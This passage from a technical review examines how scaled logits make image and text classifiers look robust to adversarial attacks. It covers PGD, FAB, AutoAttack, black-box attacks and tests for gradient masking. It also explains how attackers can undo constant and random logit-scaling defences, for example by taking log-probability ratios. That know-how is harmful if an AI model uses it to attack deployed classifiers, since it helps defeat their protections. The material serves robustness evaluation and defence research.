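t* = Δ · B(B − 1) / (−S)

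where B = Σ_j exp(t(z_j − z_(1))/Δ), and S is the same sum with each term multiplied by z_j − z_(1). This formula is implicit, because B and S both contain t. With two classes, B = 1 + e^−t and S = −Δe^−t, and the formula reduces to t = 1 + e^−t. Yu and colleagues describe the function whose zero gives t* as linear in t, which overlooks this dependence. A program can't calculate t* in one pass and has to repeat the substitution or use another numerical method. For the cat photograph with its three logits, t* is about 1.23.

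The improvement over a factor of 1 is small. With two classes, the gradient is proportional to t/(1 + e^t), which is 0.269 at t = 1 and 0.278 at t = 1.28, an increase of about 3.5%. In exact arithmetic, this wouldn't change the sign of any gradient component. With more classes, t* also changes the class weights slightly.

Yu and colleagues derive separate factors for targeted attacks and for images that the attack has already pushed over the decision boundary, but they test only untargeted attacks. The factors for misclassified images can't lower the measured robust accuracy, because those images already count as failures.

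### Using angles instead of logits

SI-PGD, the attack from *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, replaces the logits with angles inside the last layer. If h is the layer's input and w_i is the weight vector for class i, the attack uses

cos θ_i = w_i·h / (‖w_i‖ ‖h‖)

and raises CE(15 cos θ, y). Multiplying the weights or h by a positive number changes none of the cosines, and a factor applied after the layer never enters the loss. This is true even if the factor depends on the image. In the paper's scaling test, where PGD's result had changed markedly, that of SI-PGD stayed the same.

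The factor of 15 is itself a fixed scale. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so the largest possible gap in the loss is 15 × 2 = 30. This is well below the 32-bit underflow thresholds but above the 16-bit ones. The paper's proof that the gradient cannot vanish omits the factor of 15 and assumes that underflow requires a gap of about 100,000. Its conclusion holds for 32-bit arithmetic only because a gap of 30 is also too small to cause underflow.

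SI-PGD's more serious weakness is that its cosines omit the biases and the lengths of the weight vectors, both of which affect the classifier's decision. Suppose h = (4, 3), the cat weights are (3, 0) and the dog weights are (0.8, 0.6), with no biases. The cat logit is 12 and the dog logit is 5, so the classifier chooses "cat". But cos θ is 0.8 for cat and 1 for dog, so by the attack's measure the image is already misclassified. The loss therefore doesn't reliably show whether the attack is approaching the real decision boundary.

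On seven published defences, SI-PGD gave the lowest robust accuracy of the four 20-step attacks compared in the paper. It beat cross-entropy and DLR by more than it beat the margin loss. On a network trained with TRADES, robust accuracy was 57.16% with cross-entropy, 57.15% with DLR, 55.45% with the margin loss and 55.27% with SI-PGD. On a smaller TRADES network whose training included a cosine term, SI-PGD was weaker than the margin loss, leaving robust accuracy at 54.77% compared with 53.56%. AutoAttack reduced that network's accuracy to 50.60%.

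### Projecting onto the decision boundary

DeepFool, from 2016, and its successor FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, don't try to raise a loss at all. They estimate where the decision boundary is and move there. For each wrong class l, they approximate the network by a linear function around the current image. The boundary between l and the correct class c is then a flat surface, and its distance is

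d_l = |z_l − z_c| / ‖∇z_l − ∇z_c‖

For attacks limited by the largest pixel change, the length in the denominator is the sum of the absolute values. In the one-pixel example, dog's boundary is 1/5 = 0.2 away and fox's is 1.2/15 = 0.08 away. The attack therefore targets fox, although dog has the larger logit, and finds the adversarial example that the margin and DLR losses miss.

DeepFool moves to the nearest boundary, recalculates and stops as soon as the class changes. As Croce and Hein explain, it has no reason to stay close to the original image, so it often overestimates the smallest perturbation. FAB adds several steps to correct this:

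1. Find the wrong class with the nearest estimated boundary.
2. Find the closest points on that boundary to the current image and to the original image, keeping all pixels within their permitted range.
3. Move to a mixture of these two points, giving the second a weight of at most 0.1, and go about 5% further to help cross the real boundary.
4. If the new image is misclassified, save it if it is the closest so far, then move a tenth of the way back towards the original and continue.
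5. At the end, search along the line between the best adversarial image and the original for a point still closer to the boundary.

Croce and Hein prove that FAB returns the same image if all the logits are multiplied by any α > 0 or have the same constant added to them. Scaling multiplies both the logit gaps and their gradients by α. This multiplies both sides of each estimated boundary's equation by α, so the boundary and the distance to it don't change. Every later step uses only these boundaries and distances or, in the final search, a ratio of logit gaps. This is why FAB needed no rescaling to reduce the accuracy of Pang and colleagues' network to 0.3%.

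The proposition covers scaling by a constant α but not by an input-dependent factor s(x). Such a factor adds the same m∇s term to FAB's gradients as to the margin loss's gradient, which tilts the estimated boundary. The error shrinks as the image approaches the real boundary, where the logit gap m is zero.

FAB also takes a lot of computation when there are many classes, because it needs a gradient for each one. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Croce and Hein instead run FAB against one target class at a time, working through the highest-scoring wrong classes.

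### AutoAttack

Since each method has its own failures, Croce and Hein combined four of them in AutoAttack:

- APGD on cross-entropy
- APGD on the targeted DLR loss, with the nine highest-scoring wrong classes as targets
- targeted FAB, with the same nine targets
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's scores but no gradients

An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. The three gradient attacks take 100 steps per run, and Square Attack gets 5,000 queries. APGD adjusts its own step size, so the user has nothing to tune. It starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at preset steps. If the loss rose in fewer than 75% of the recent steps, or its best value has stopped improving, APGD halves the step size and returns to the best image so far.

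The table gives robust accuracy for three networks from Croce and Hein's evaluation. The third uses a "k-winners-take-all" defence, which makes the network's output jump as the image changes.

| Network | Cross-entropy | Targeted DLR | Targeted FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets, CIFAR-10 | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Neural level sets, MNIST | 99.10% | 94.16% | 95.26% | 90.86% | 90.85% |
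| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

On the k-winners-take-all network, accuracy under FAB was 79.28%, the same as on unaltered images, so the attack found no adversarial examples. A method that corrects the scale still needs useful logit gradients, and it can't fix a gradient that was lost inside the network or that leads to a local maximum.

AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 networks without random components. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. Targeted DLR was the most dependable single attack. It was never more than 12 points behind the best of AutoAttack's four attacks, whereas the cross-entropy attack was up to 89 points behind.

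### One network under seven attacks

Yu and colleagues compared the losses on the same networks, using 100 steps of PGD with momentum and a gradually decreasing step size. They also included GAMA-PGD, a 2020 attack by Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues that adds a term based on the network's output for the unaltered image. The AutoAttack figures come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. The second and third networks were trained on CIFAR-10, the second with TRADES and the third with YOPO, a faster form of adversarial training.

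| Attack | Neural level sets | TRADES | YOPO | Adversarial training, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 79.12% | 55.21% | 46.05% | 32.16% |
| GAMA-PGD | 79.69% | 53.38% | 45.30% | 29.72% |
| DLR | 45.10% | 54.11% | 47.55% | 32.80% |
| Margin loss | 40.07% | 53.94% | 47.02% | 32.24% |
| MIFPE | 40.15% | 53.27% | 45.08% | 30.06% |
| T-MIFPE | 40.12% | 53.27% | 45.08% | 30.08% |
| AutoAttack | 39.77% | 53.08% | 44.83% | 29.22% |

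The neural level sets network classifies 81.30% of unaltered images correctly, and the attack using cross-entropy found adversarial examples for only about 2% of the test images. Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss lowered the measured robust accuracy by 39 points, to within 0.3 points of AutoAttack's figure, so nearly all of the error in the cross-entropy measurement came from the logit scale.

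GAMA-PGD failed just as badly, although it was one of the best attacks on the other three networks, probably because it works with softmax probabilities. Unlike a margin between logits, a margin between probabilities, p_y − p_i, is still vulnerable to underflow, because its gradient contains the wrong classes' probabilities as factors, and these have already rounded to zero.

Although the huge logits hid the network's weaknesses, the remaining 40% appears to be genuine robustness. Several very different attacks reduce accuracy to about the same value, which isn't far below the 44.04% that AutoAttack measured for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. Atzmon and colleagues reported 43.17%, only about 3 points above Croce and Hein's result, so they can't have relied on cross-entropy PGD alone. They also reported 97.35% for their MNIST network, which was 6.5 points too high.

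### Does rounding explain the smaller gains?

On the other CIFAR-10 networks that Yu and colleagues attacked under an ℓ∞ limit, robust accuracy was 0.6 to 3.2 points lower with T-MIFPE than with cross-entropy. Under an ℓ2 limit, it was 0.06 to 1.14 points lower. They attribute these gains to rounding error in the cross-entropy gradient. But these are ordinary adversarially trained networks, and the logit gaps that Yu and Xu plotted for TRADES are no larger than about 10. Gaps of that size can't cause underflow, and the rounding error should be tiny. With two classes and a gap of 10, 1 − p_y is 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, and 32-bit rounding changes it by at most 3 × 10⁻⁸, which is less than 0.1%. An error this small can reverse the sign of a gradient entry only if the contributions to that entry almost cancel.

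To support the rounding explanation, Yu and Xu held the rescaled margin at a chosen value throughout the attack. The attack worked best when the margin was near 1, where the calculated rounding error was also smallest. But changing the rescaled margin also changes the weights of the wrong classes, so this correlation can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Yu and Xu repeated the experiment in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. The attack failed at a different threshold in each format, as expected from underflow, but otherwise followed a similar pattern, and ordinary PGD gave nearly the same robust accuracy in all three. They conclude that higher precision is not a practical remedy. The result also counts against their explanation that rounding causes the extra one to three points. Numbers near 1 are spaced about 500 million times more finely in 64-bit arithmetic than in 32-bit,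 so 64-bit arithmetic should have removed those points if rounding were responsible.

A better mix of classes in the gradient explains the results more easily than reduced rounding error does. The margin and DLR losses avoid the softmax and its rounding errors, yet they did worse than cross-entropy on the YOPO network and no better on the ImageNet network. Both losses use only one or two rival classes, while MIFPE and T-MIFPE use them all and lowered robust accuracy on both networks. Yu and Xu also found that their attack became stronger as more classes contributed to the gradient. They controlled the number of classes by choosing a scale at which the lower-ranked ones underflowed, so their test doesn't separate the effect of the number from that of the scale. The result is still what one would expect if spreading the weight over several classes helps the attack.

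Comparing MIFPE with T-MIFPE also suggests that the exact scaling factor matters little once the gradient is usable and the nearby classes have reasonable weights. Replacing MIFPE's rescaled margin of 1 with T-MIFPE's calculated optimum lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.19 points on any of the CIFAR-10 networks and slightly raised it on ImageNet.

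## Does scaling stop attackers who see only the outputs?

An attacker who can only send inputs to a classifier and read its outputs has no access to its gradients. Logit scaling can still hinder the attack, but only if the attack relies on the returned scores and the attacker can't recover the logit differences from them.

### What each kind of attacker loses

Most score-based attackers try to shrink the gap between the two highest scores. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) describes the usual method, in which the attacker alters the image slightly, queries the classifier, and keeps the new image if the gap has shrunk. The attacker repeats this until the class changes or the queries run out.

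With two classes, the gap between the probabilities is

p_y − p_other = tanh(αm/2)

This gap rises with the margin m at every positive α, so in exact arithmetic a constant factor wouldn't change which images the attacker keeps, but rounding can change this. Suppose an altered image lowers the margin from 2 to 1.9. At α = 1 the gap falls from 0.762 to 0.740. At α = 10 it falls from 1 − 4 × 10⁻⁹ to 1 − 1.1 × 10⁻⁸. A service that returns four decimal places reports 1.0000 both times, so the attacker discards a useful change, and an attacker who estimates the gradient from such differences gets zero.

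Decision-based attackers lose nothing, because they use only the predicted class. Brendel and colleagues demonstrated this with their Boundary Attack, which works backwards from a large perturbation:

1. Start from random noise that the classifier already puts in a wrong class.
2. Take a small random step, then move slightly towards the original image.
3. Keep the new image only if the classifier still gets it wrong.
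4. Repeat until the image stops getting closer to the original.

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reports tests of the Boundary Attack on networks trained with defensive distillation, whose enlarged logits made FGSM fail. Measured in ordinary distance rather than the squared distance the paper uses, the typical perturbation was 8% larger than on undistilled networks for MNIST and 52% larger for CIFAR-10. These modest increases reflect real differences between the networks' decision boundaries, as in Carlini and Wagner's tests. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019), which describes a faster decision-based attack, likewise reports that defensive distillation had little influence on the number of queries needed.

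Transfer attackers lose nothing either, because only the target's decisions determine whether their examples work.

### Undoing a constant factor

Some services return log-probabilities. If the service calculates them directly from the scaled logits, then

log p_i = αz_i − log Σ_j exp(αz_j)

The last term is the same for every class, so it cancels when the attacker subtracts one log-probability from another:

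log p_i − log p_j = α(z_i − z_j)

For the cat photograph at α = 100, the log-probabilities are 0, −200 and −300. Dividing them by 100 and applying the softmax recovers the original probabilities, 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The attacker doesn't need to know α, because any divisor that brings the numbers into a usable range works. An attacker who only compares margins can skip the division.

Multiplying the logits by a constant protects the scores only if the probabilities are also rounded. If the service returns all the digits, an attacker can recover the logit differences by taking logarithms. At α = 10, the probability of "dog" is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and its logarithm gives the logit difference of −20. At α = 100, the probability underflows to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and the difference can no longer be recovered from it. Rounding to four decimal places loses this information at a much smaller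 α, once αm exceeds about 10.

### Overconfident text classifiers

The most detailed study of this effect, *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), concerns text. Raina, Tan and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a language model, to label film reviews as positive or negative, then changed only its test temperature. They attacked it with BAE, TextFooler and PWWS, which replace words, and DeepWordBug, which alters characters. They call DeepWordBug a white-box attack, although the title of the paper that introduced it includes the word "black-box".

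Lowering the temperature (raising α) increased the model's average confidence from 97.08% to 99.98%. Its accuracy stayed at 88.96% on unaltered reviews but rose from 20.42% to 59.29% under PWWS. The table gives accuracy under each attack, before and after the two repairs described below.

| Model | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.39% | 17.82% | 20.42% | 20.11% |
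| Overconfident | 37.71% | 54.35% | 59.29% | 65.60% |
| Overconfident, calibrated | 31.39% | 17.82% | 20.45% | 21.64% |
| Overconfident, optimised temperature | 31.39% | 17.82% | 20.90% | 21.06% |
| Underconfident | 31.21% | 20.98% | 25.17% | 32.18% |
| Underconfident, calibrated | 31.52% | 21.89% | 27.58% | 31.52% |
| Underconfident, optimised temperature | 31.44% | 17.82% | 20.86% | 21.98% |

The same happened with other models and tasks. On AGNews, a set of news articles in four classes, accuracy under PWWS rose from 42.25% to 88.21%, compared with 93.75% on unaltered articles.

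Raina and colleagues attribute the failures to noisy feedback. PWWS and TextFooler first rank the words of a review by their influence on the output, so the researchers compared the rankings for the original and overconfident models. The average rank correlation was only 0.28 for PWWS and 0.29 for TextFooler, where 1 means identical rankings. Rounding is a likely cause of these low correlations. With two classes, the probability of the correct class always rises with the margin, so ranking words by how much removing them lowers that probability should give the same order at every scale. But if rounding makes many of those drops equal, the order becomes arbitrary.

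Rounding may also explain the result for the underconfident model, which Raina and colleagues made by raising the temperature until the average confidence was 50.00007%, or 7 × 10⁻⁷ above one half. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers just above one half are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so only about 12 representable steps separate a typical prediction from a tie. Many changes to a review would therefore leave the stored probability unchanged. The averaging over wrong classes that affected GAIRAT can't explain this result, because small logits can't misdirect a two-class gradient in exact arithmetic.

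### Removing the false gain

The first repair was temperature scaling, the standard calibration method described earlier. The attacker fitted the temperature on some labelled reviews and ran the attack on the rescaled outputs. Raina and colleagues then tested the altered reviews on the unmodified model. Temperature scaling removed all but 0.03 points of the overconfident model's 38.87-point gain under PWWS.

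Calibration failed on the underconfident model, whose average confidence was still 50.00004% afterwards. Raina and colleagues suggest that finding the right temperature is harder because it has to lie between 0 and 1. The tiny logits probably also contribute, because they make the calibration loss almost flat at the starting temperature, so gradient descent has only very small gradients to work with.

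Their second repair uses a numerical search to find the temperature at which the attack lowers accuracy most. For each candidate temperature, they run DeepWordBug on a set of validation reviews and measure the model's accuracy. The search needs no gradient. It brought the underconfident model's accuracy to within two points of the original model's under every attack. Since the two models make identical decisions, the remaining differences come from the attacks.

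Calibration is also less conspicuous than the second repair, because it needs only queries with ordinary reviews. The second repair sends many near-copies of the same text, which a service might notice and block.

### Overconfidence by accident

Raina and colleagues first saw the extreme confidence in a model trained with Danskin's descent direction (DDi), a method that combines several adversarial examples to choose each training step. DDi also normalises the training gradient, which means dividing it by its own length:

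θ ← θ − β · g / ‖g‖

Here θ is the model's weights, g is the gradient of the training loss and β is the step size. Standard training usually either leaves g unchanged or shortens it only when it is unusually long.

They traced the overconfidence to this division. Switching it off lowered the DDi model's average confidence on PWWS examples from 99.91% to 86.16%, and adding it to ordinary training without adversarial examples raised the average from 86.04% to 99.93%. They didn't work out why, but the formula suggests a reason. Once a model classifies its training examples well, the gradient shrinks and ordinary training slows down. The division keeps every step at full length, so training can go on enlarging the logits.

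The models looked far more robust as a result. Accuracy under PWWS was 61.07% for the DDi model and 53.03% for the model with ordinary training plus normalisation. Calibration lowered these figures to 23.08% and 21.36%, close to the original model's 20.42%. The paper also tested versions of DDi with more adversarial examples and more attack steps during training. In one of these, accuracy under PWWS before calibration averaged 50.59%, with a standard deviation of 21 points across runs, so the apparent gain in robustness can depend heavily on the training run.

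### Does a higher training temperature help?

Raina and colleagues separately claim that training at a high temperature gives real robustness. They divided the logits by 200 during training, with gradient normalisation but without distillation, and calibrated the finished model before attacking it. On film reviews, this model's accuracy was 31.49% under the PWWS attack and 35.18% under DeepWordBug, compared with 21.36% and 21.11% for a model trained at T = 1. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by one percentage point.

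Without calibration, accuracy under PWWS was 61.01%, so only about a quarter of the apparent improvement remained after calibration. The researchers also built adversarial reviews on the model trained at T = 1 and tested them on the new model, which classified 47.53% of the PWWS examples correctly. The calibrated direct attack was therefore stronger than the transferred one, as one would expect if calibration had repaired it.

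Their explanation for the gain is weak. They argue that a high training temperature pushes the logits further apart and so increases the distance to the class boundary "in the logit space". As with the margin guarantees, a larger logit gap doesn't help if the logits become proportionally more sensitive to changes in the text.

The gain also varies between tasks. On a paraphrase-detection dataset, accuracy under PWWS rose from 28.63% to 32.75% at T = 10 but fell to 24.63% at T = 50. On AGNews, accuracy fell from 43.00% to 37.58% at T = 20. With only 10,000 AGNews training articles, a higher temperature helped again, which suggests that the amount of training data matters. Several comparisons with adversarially trained models are less reliable because the figures for T = 1 with gradient normalisation are identical to those given elsewhere for training without it.

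The film-review result is reasonable evidence of a modest real improvement, though Raina and colleagues checked it with calibration rather than their stronger temperature search. It doesn't carry over to images, where Carlini and Wagner found almost no link between training temperature and the distance to adversarial examples. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (2025) reports "enormous robustness" for image classifiers trained at high temperatures. However, that robustness is against gradient-based untargeted attacks, the kind that enlarged logits disable.

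### A new random factor for every query

An attacker can adapt to a constant factor, so *Random Logit Scaling* draws a new one for each query. The method multiplies all the logits by a factor α chosen uniformly from a range, mainly 0.5 to 10 or 0.5 to 1,000. For the cat photograph, the returned probability of "cat" is 0.629 at α = 0.5 and 0.999999998 at α = 10.

This breaks the comparison that score-based attacks depend on. Suppose a two-class network has a margin of 2 and the attacker's first query draws α = 0.5. The probability gap is then tanh(0.5), or 0.46. An image with a margin of 1.9 is a better candidate, but if the attacker tries it next, its gap will be smaller only if its own α is below 0.526. The chance of that is about 1 in 360 with the narrow range and about 1 in 38,000 with the wide range. An attack that uses the lowest gap so far as its benchmark can therefore get stuck after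 one low draw.

The paper tested five attacks with ε = 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries per image. NES, Bandit and ZO-signSGD estimate gradients from the scores, SignHunter estimates only the signs of the gradients, and Square Attack, which is part of AutoAttack, uses random search. The table gives attack success rates on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, α from 0.5 to 10 | CIFAR-10, α from 0.5 to 1,000 | ImageNet, no defence | ImageNet, α from 0.5 to 1,000 |
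|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99.48% | 79.36% | 73.03% | 99.34% | 56.88% |
| Bandit | 100% | 25.73% | 1.56% | 99.6% | 27.54% |
| Square Attack | 100% | 59.85% | 43.05% | 100% | 48.52% |
| SignHunter | 100% | 18.83% | 17.85% | 100% | 21.41% |
| ZO-signSGD | 94.56% | 64.22% | 65.36% | 79.18% | 48.47% |

Random scaling usually did better than defences that add noise to the image, the internal features or the logits, and those defences also reduced accuracy somewhat. But the protection depends on how common adversarial examples are. With ε doubled to 0.1, Square Attack succeeded on 85.48% of the CIFAR-10 images even when the scaling factor came from the wide range.

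In another test, Square Attack's success rate against the wide range was 44.5% with a budget of either 1,000 or 5,000 queries. The average number of queries per success was also the same at both budgets, 57.22, which suggests that the 4,000 extra queries produced no new successes. The attack getting stuck is a more likely explanation for such plateaus than the "genuine robustness" the paper infers, since scaling leaves the set of adversarial examples unchanged. An attacker could query the current image again before each comparison, so that an old low draw no longer counts. In the two-class example, the attacker would then make the right choice about 53% of the time with the narrow range, which allows slow progress.

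### What happens to the confidences

The paper measures how far the defence moves the probabilities by taking the ℓ2 distance between the original and returned lists. On CIFAR-10, the average distance was 0.022 for the narrow range and 0.027 for the wide one, similar to the averages for the noise defences. The average was small partly because the network was already very confident about most images. For individual images, the distance reached 0.79.

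The calibration error, which measures the average difference between confidence and accuracy, is more informative. It rose from 0.027 to 0.040 with the narrow range and 0.045 with the wide one. The network misclassifies 4.47% of images, so its calibration error would be 0.0447 if it gave every answer 100% confidence. With the wide range, nearly every output therefore seems to be just a class label with a probability of 1.

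Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, reached a similar view by comparing the gradient implied by the defended scores with the true one. For random scaling with the narrow range, the two gradients sometimes pointed in almost the same direction and were sometimes nearly perpendicular. They suggest that the gradients are nearly perpendicular when scaling pushes all the probability onto one class, which leaves the attacker no slope to follow.

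### Averaging over queries

*Random Logit Scaling* tested an adaptive attack in which the attacker queries each candidate image k times and averages the outputs. Against the narrow range, Square Attack's success rate rose from 40.48% at k = 1 to 55.48% at k = 10. In a separate test on other images, it was 62.45% at k = 25 and 74.07% at k = 100. Against the wide range, it reached 73.24% at k = 100. Averaging therefore recovers much of what the defence hides, using up to 100 queries per step. Javeri and colleagues tested the narrow range on an ImageNet vision transformer, where averaging ten queries gave Square Attack a success rate of 36.19%.

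The same paper shows that an attack's success can depend heavily on how it is adapted to the defence. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proposed an earlier defence that alters the logits slightly, so that attackers who follow the scores search in the wrong direction. One version makes the attacker's loss rise and fall in a wave, creating false low points where the search gets trapped. *Random Logit Scaling* introduces an attack called Pendulum, which switches between lowering and raising the loss whenever it stops making progress. Pendulum increased Square Attack's success rate against that defence from 45.80% to 81.42%. Fu and colleagues found that a similar switch reduced accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5%.

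### Ratios need only one query

*Random Logit Scaling* assumes that the service returns the scaled logits, so an attacker can divide the gap between the two largest logits by the gap between the largest and the third-largest. The random factor multiplies every logit alike, so it cancels within a single query, which is more efficient than averaging over many. This ratio is the DLR loss without its minus sign, and the attacker can minimise it by random search, without a gradient. Full-precision log-probabilities work equally well. The paper's appendix comes close to this attack, because it derives p′_i/p′_j = (p_i/p_j)^α, where p′ is the scaled probability. Taking logarithms turns the exponent α into a multiplier, and dividing two such logarithms removes it.

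The paper tested no attack of this kind, so its success rates don't apply to an attacker who uses ratios. This omission matters because an attacker can calculate the ratios without making extra queries. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) makes the same point about defences against copying a model. It sets no limit on what an attacker may compute from collected outputs, and warns that evaluations that ignore this processing may overstate robustness.

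With two classes no such ratio is available, so the attacker needs repeated queries. With the narrow range, averaging takes roughly 5,500 queries per image to tell apart two margins that differ by 1%, if the typical error is to be no larger than that gap. Keeping the largest difference from each batch instead takes about 130, because the largest of many draws quickly settles near the upper limit b. The attacker doesn't have to know b, because it is the same for both images.

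The format of the output therefore matters more than the randomness:

| What the service returns | Constant factor | New random factor for each query |
|---|---|---|
| Logits or full log-probabilities | Subtract, then divide by any constant | Take a ratio, or the largest of many differences with two classes |
| 32-bit probabilities | Take logarithms, unless they have underflowed | The same calculations, on answers that have not underflowed |
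| Rounded probabilities | Often only the class is left | Average the answers, or use only the class |
| The class alone | Nothing to undo | Nothing to undo |

In the second row, the attacker may need many queries. If the largest logit is 12 above the third-largest, the third-largest probability underflows unless α is below about 8.7. The attacker can use 86% of the answers with the narrow range, but only about 1 in 120 with the wide range.

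### When is a higher query cost a real benefit?

*Random Logit Scaling* acknowledges that the defence does not work against decision-based attacks, but adds that these attacks need thousands of queries where score-based attacks may need dozens. On ImageNet, Square Attack averaged 74 queries against the undefended network. Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack used 1.2 million on a similar network, though it sought the smallest possible perturbation and would have reached an imperceptible one much sooner. If a query costs a tenth of a cent, 74 queries cost about 7 cents, 5,000 cost $5 and 1.2 million cost $1,200.

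Such an increase can protect a service if attackers can't obtain the model, have no good substitute for it and can't make unlimited queries. A service that limits each account to a few hundred queries a day would stop many attackers who need thousands, and long runs of nearly identical images are easier to detect. The increase also matters when an attack has to finish quickly, or when the attacker needs a different adversarial example for every target.

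The extra queries caused by random scaling matter much less when one success is enough. Because scaling never changes the predicted class, an adversarial image that works once will work on every later query, whatever factor the service draws. The attacker can search once, then reuse or share the image. If the model leaks, or someone trains a close enough copy, the attacker can search without querying the service.

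Returning only the class is a simpler way than random scaling to make attacks need more queries. It blocks ratios, logarithms and averaging, and it forces every query-based attacker to use a decision-based method. Random scaling is worth considering only where users need confidence scores, and then the narrow range is the better candidate because the wide one leaves so little information in the scores. But the service would have to round the scores coarsely enough to prevent the ratio calculation, and nobody has yet shown that rounded, randomly scaled scores are still useful.

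## How can scale artefacts be told apart from real robustness?

High robust accuracy under PGD can mean that a network has few adversarial examples, or only that its logits are badly scaled. An evaluator can tell which is true with a series of tests, ordered roughly by how much computation they take, from a single pass through the network to attacks that need thousands of queries per image.

### Tests of the logit scale

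The test that needs the least computation is to record the margin of every correctly classified image. In 32-bit arithmetic, a margin above about 104 leaves cross-entropy PGD with no gradient, and a margin above 16.6 leaves it with an incomplete one. This test requires the logits, because rounded confidences hide large margins. It also helps to record how far the runner-up leads the other wrong classes, since a small lead is a warning sign that the logits are too small. Unusual margins suggest that an attack may fail, but they don't show how many adversarial examples exist. The neural level sets network, for example, has margins in the thousands and still appears to have about 40% real robust accuracy.

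One backward pass gives the share of gradient entries that are exactly zero and the share of images whose gradient is entirely zero. PGD cannot move those images. The evaluator can also compute the gradient of the margin, which bypasses the softmax, to find where the gradient disappeared. If the margin gradient is nonzero where the cross-entropy gradient is zero, the loss calculation is at fault. If both are zero, the cause lies deeper in the network, for example in saturated neurons. A nonzero cross-entropy gradient proves little, because it may still lack the term for the correct class or give too much weight to distant classes.

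Repeating the attack in 64-bit arithmetic tests directly for rounding. If the same attack from the same starting points now finds many more adversarial examples, rounding was stopping it. The whole network has to run in 64-bit. If only the logits are converted and the margin is 120, the wrong class's probability of 8 × 10⁻⁵³ is nonzero in the softmax, but a gradient that small rounds to zero when backpropagation returns to the 32-bit layers. Many graphics processors are slow at 64-bit arithmetic, so the evaluator may have to test only a few hundred images.

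If switching to 64-bit arithmetic doesn't change the result, scale may still be the problem. Large margins can exceed the 64-bit thresholds too, and when the logits are too small, the problem isn't rounding, so higher precision doesn't fix it.

The next test is to run PGD with the logits multiplied by different powers of ten, for instance from α = 10⁻⁴ to α = 10². The logits are probably too large if the attack works best well below α = 1, and probably too small if it works best above 1, as with GAIRAT. Powers of ten are close enough together because, if the range is wide enough, at least one of them puts an image's starting αm between 1 and 16.6, where the 32-bit gradient is complete.

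An image counts as robust only if it survives every run. Suppose half the images fail only at α = 0.01 and the other half only at α = 1. Each run then gives 50% robust accuracy, but the combined figure is 0%. A flat curve shows that no constant factor improves the attack, but the attack could still be ineffective.

The evaluator can then replace cross-entropy with the margin loss or the DLR loss and keep everything else the same. The targeted DLR loss with nine target classes usually takes more compute than the sweep. Robust accuracy often differs by a few points between losses, even in well-scaled networks, because the losses weight the wrong classes differently. A gap of tens of points shows that cross-entropy is failing, but it doesn't identify the cause. If rescaling the logits closes most of the gap, scale is the likely cause.

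### Tests for any kind of gradient masking

Very large perturbations can be used to test an attack because they put known limits on true robust accuracy. At ε = 1, an attacker can turn any image into any other, so true robust accuracy is zero for every classifier that predicts at least two classes. At ε = 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier gives that grey image one label, so with ten equally common classes its true robust accuracy is at most 10%. If the accuracy measured under an attack is higher, the attack has missed adversarial examples.

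Accuracy under attack also shouldn't rise with ε. In Gomes's tests, the network with 77% accuracy under a one-step attack at ε = 8/255 had 88.5% at 16/255. But passing the large-ε test is weak evidence that a network isn't masking its gradients, because an attack with no distance limit can succeed even when it follows a poor gradient. Gomes identified six networks as masking their gradients, and PGD without a distance limit still reduced five of them to 0% accuracy and the sixth to 4%.

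The last tests use attacks that don't need the target's gradient. A transfer attack takes fairly little compute if the evaluator already has a suitable substitute network, while a decision-based attack can take thousands of queries per image. If either succeeds more often than white-box PGD, the target's gradient is giving PGD poor search directions.

On an ordinary adversarially trained network, a strong gradient attack should reduce accuracy clearly more than a gradient-free one. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) measured 15.8% accuracy under a strong gradient attack at ε = 16/255 and 26.5% under Square Attack, which is gradient-free. But this order doesn't prove that the gradient attack is strong, and gradient-free attacks can fail too. In Gomes's tests, the published defence Feature Scatter had 67.5% accuracy under PGD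 and 67.0% under the query-based attack SPSA, but 39.0% under AutoAttack.

The table shows the results to expect from each cause.

| Test | Logits too large | Logits too small | Other gradient masking | Real robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margins | often above 16.6 | wrong classes close together | any size | any size |
| Images with a zero gradient | common | rare | possible | rare |
| 64-bit attack | often stronger | no change | usually no change | no change |
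| Best α for PGD | below 1 | above 1 | no clear pattern | near 1 |
| Margin or DLR loss | much stronger | stronger | varies | within a few points |
| Accuracy at ε = 1 | may stay above 0% | 0% | may stay above 0% | 0% |
| Attacks without gradients | may beat PGD | may beat PGD | may beat PGD | weaker than PGD |

### A network that passes the scale tests

A network can pass the scale tests and still have almost no robustness. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, built such networks by placing a small denoising network, the front end, before an already trained classifier. They trained only the front end, on adversarial examples, for at most one epoch and with a learning rate of around 10⁻⁶, so the correction it adds to the image is very small. The front end has no rounding step or randomness, and gradients can flow through all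 of it.

They tested a ResNet-18 with this front end on 500 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255. They also tested a random ensemble, which picks one of three such networks for each query.

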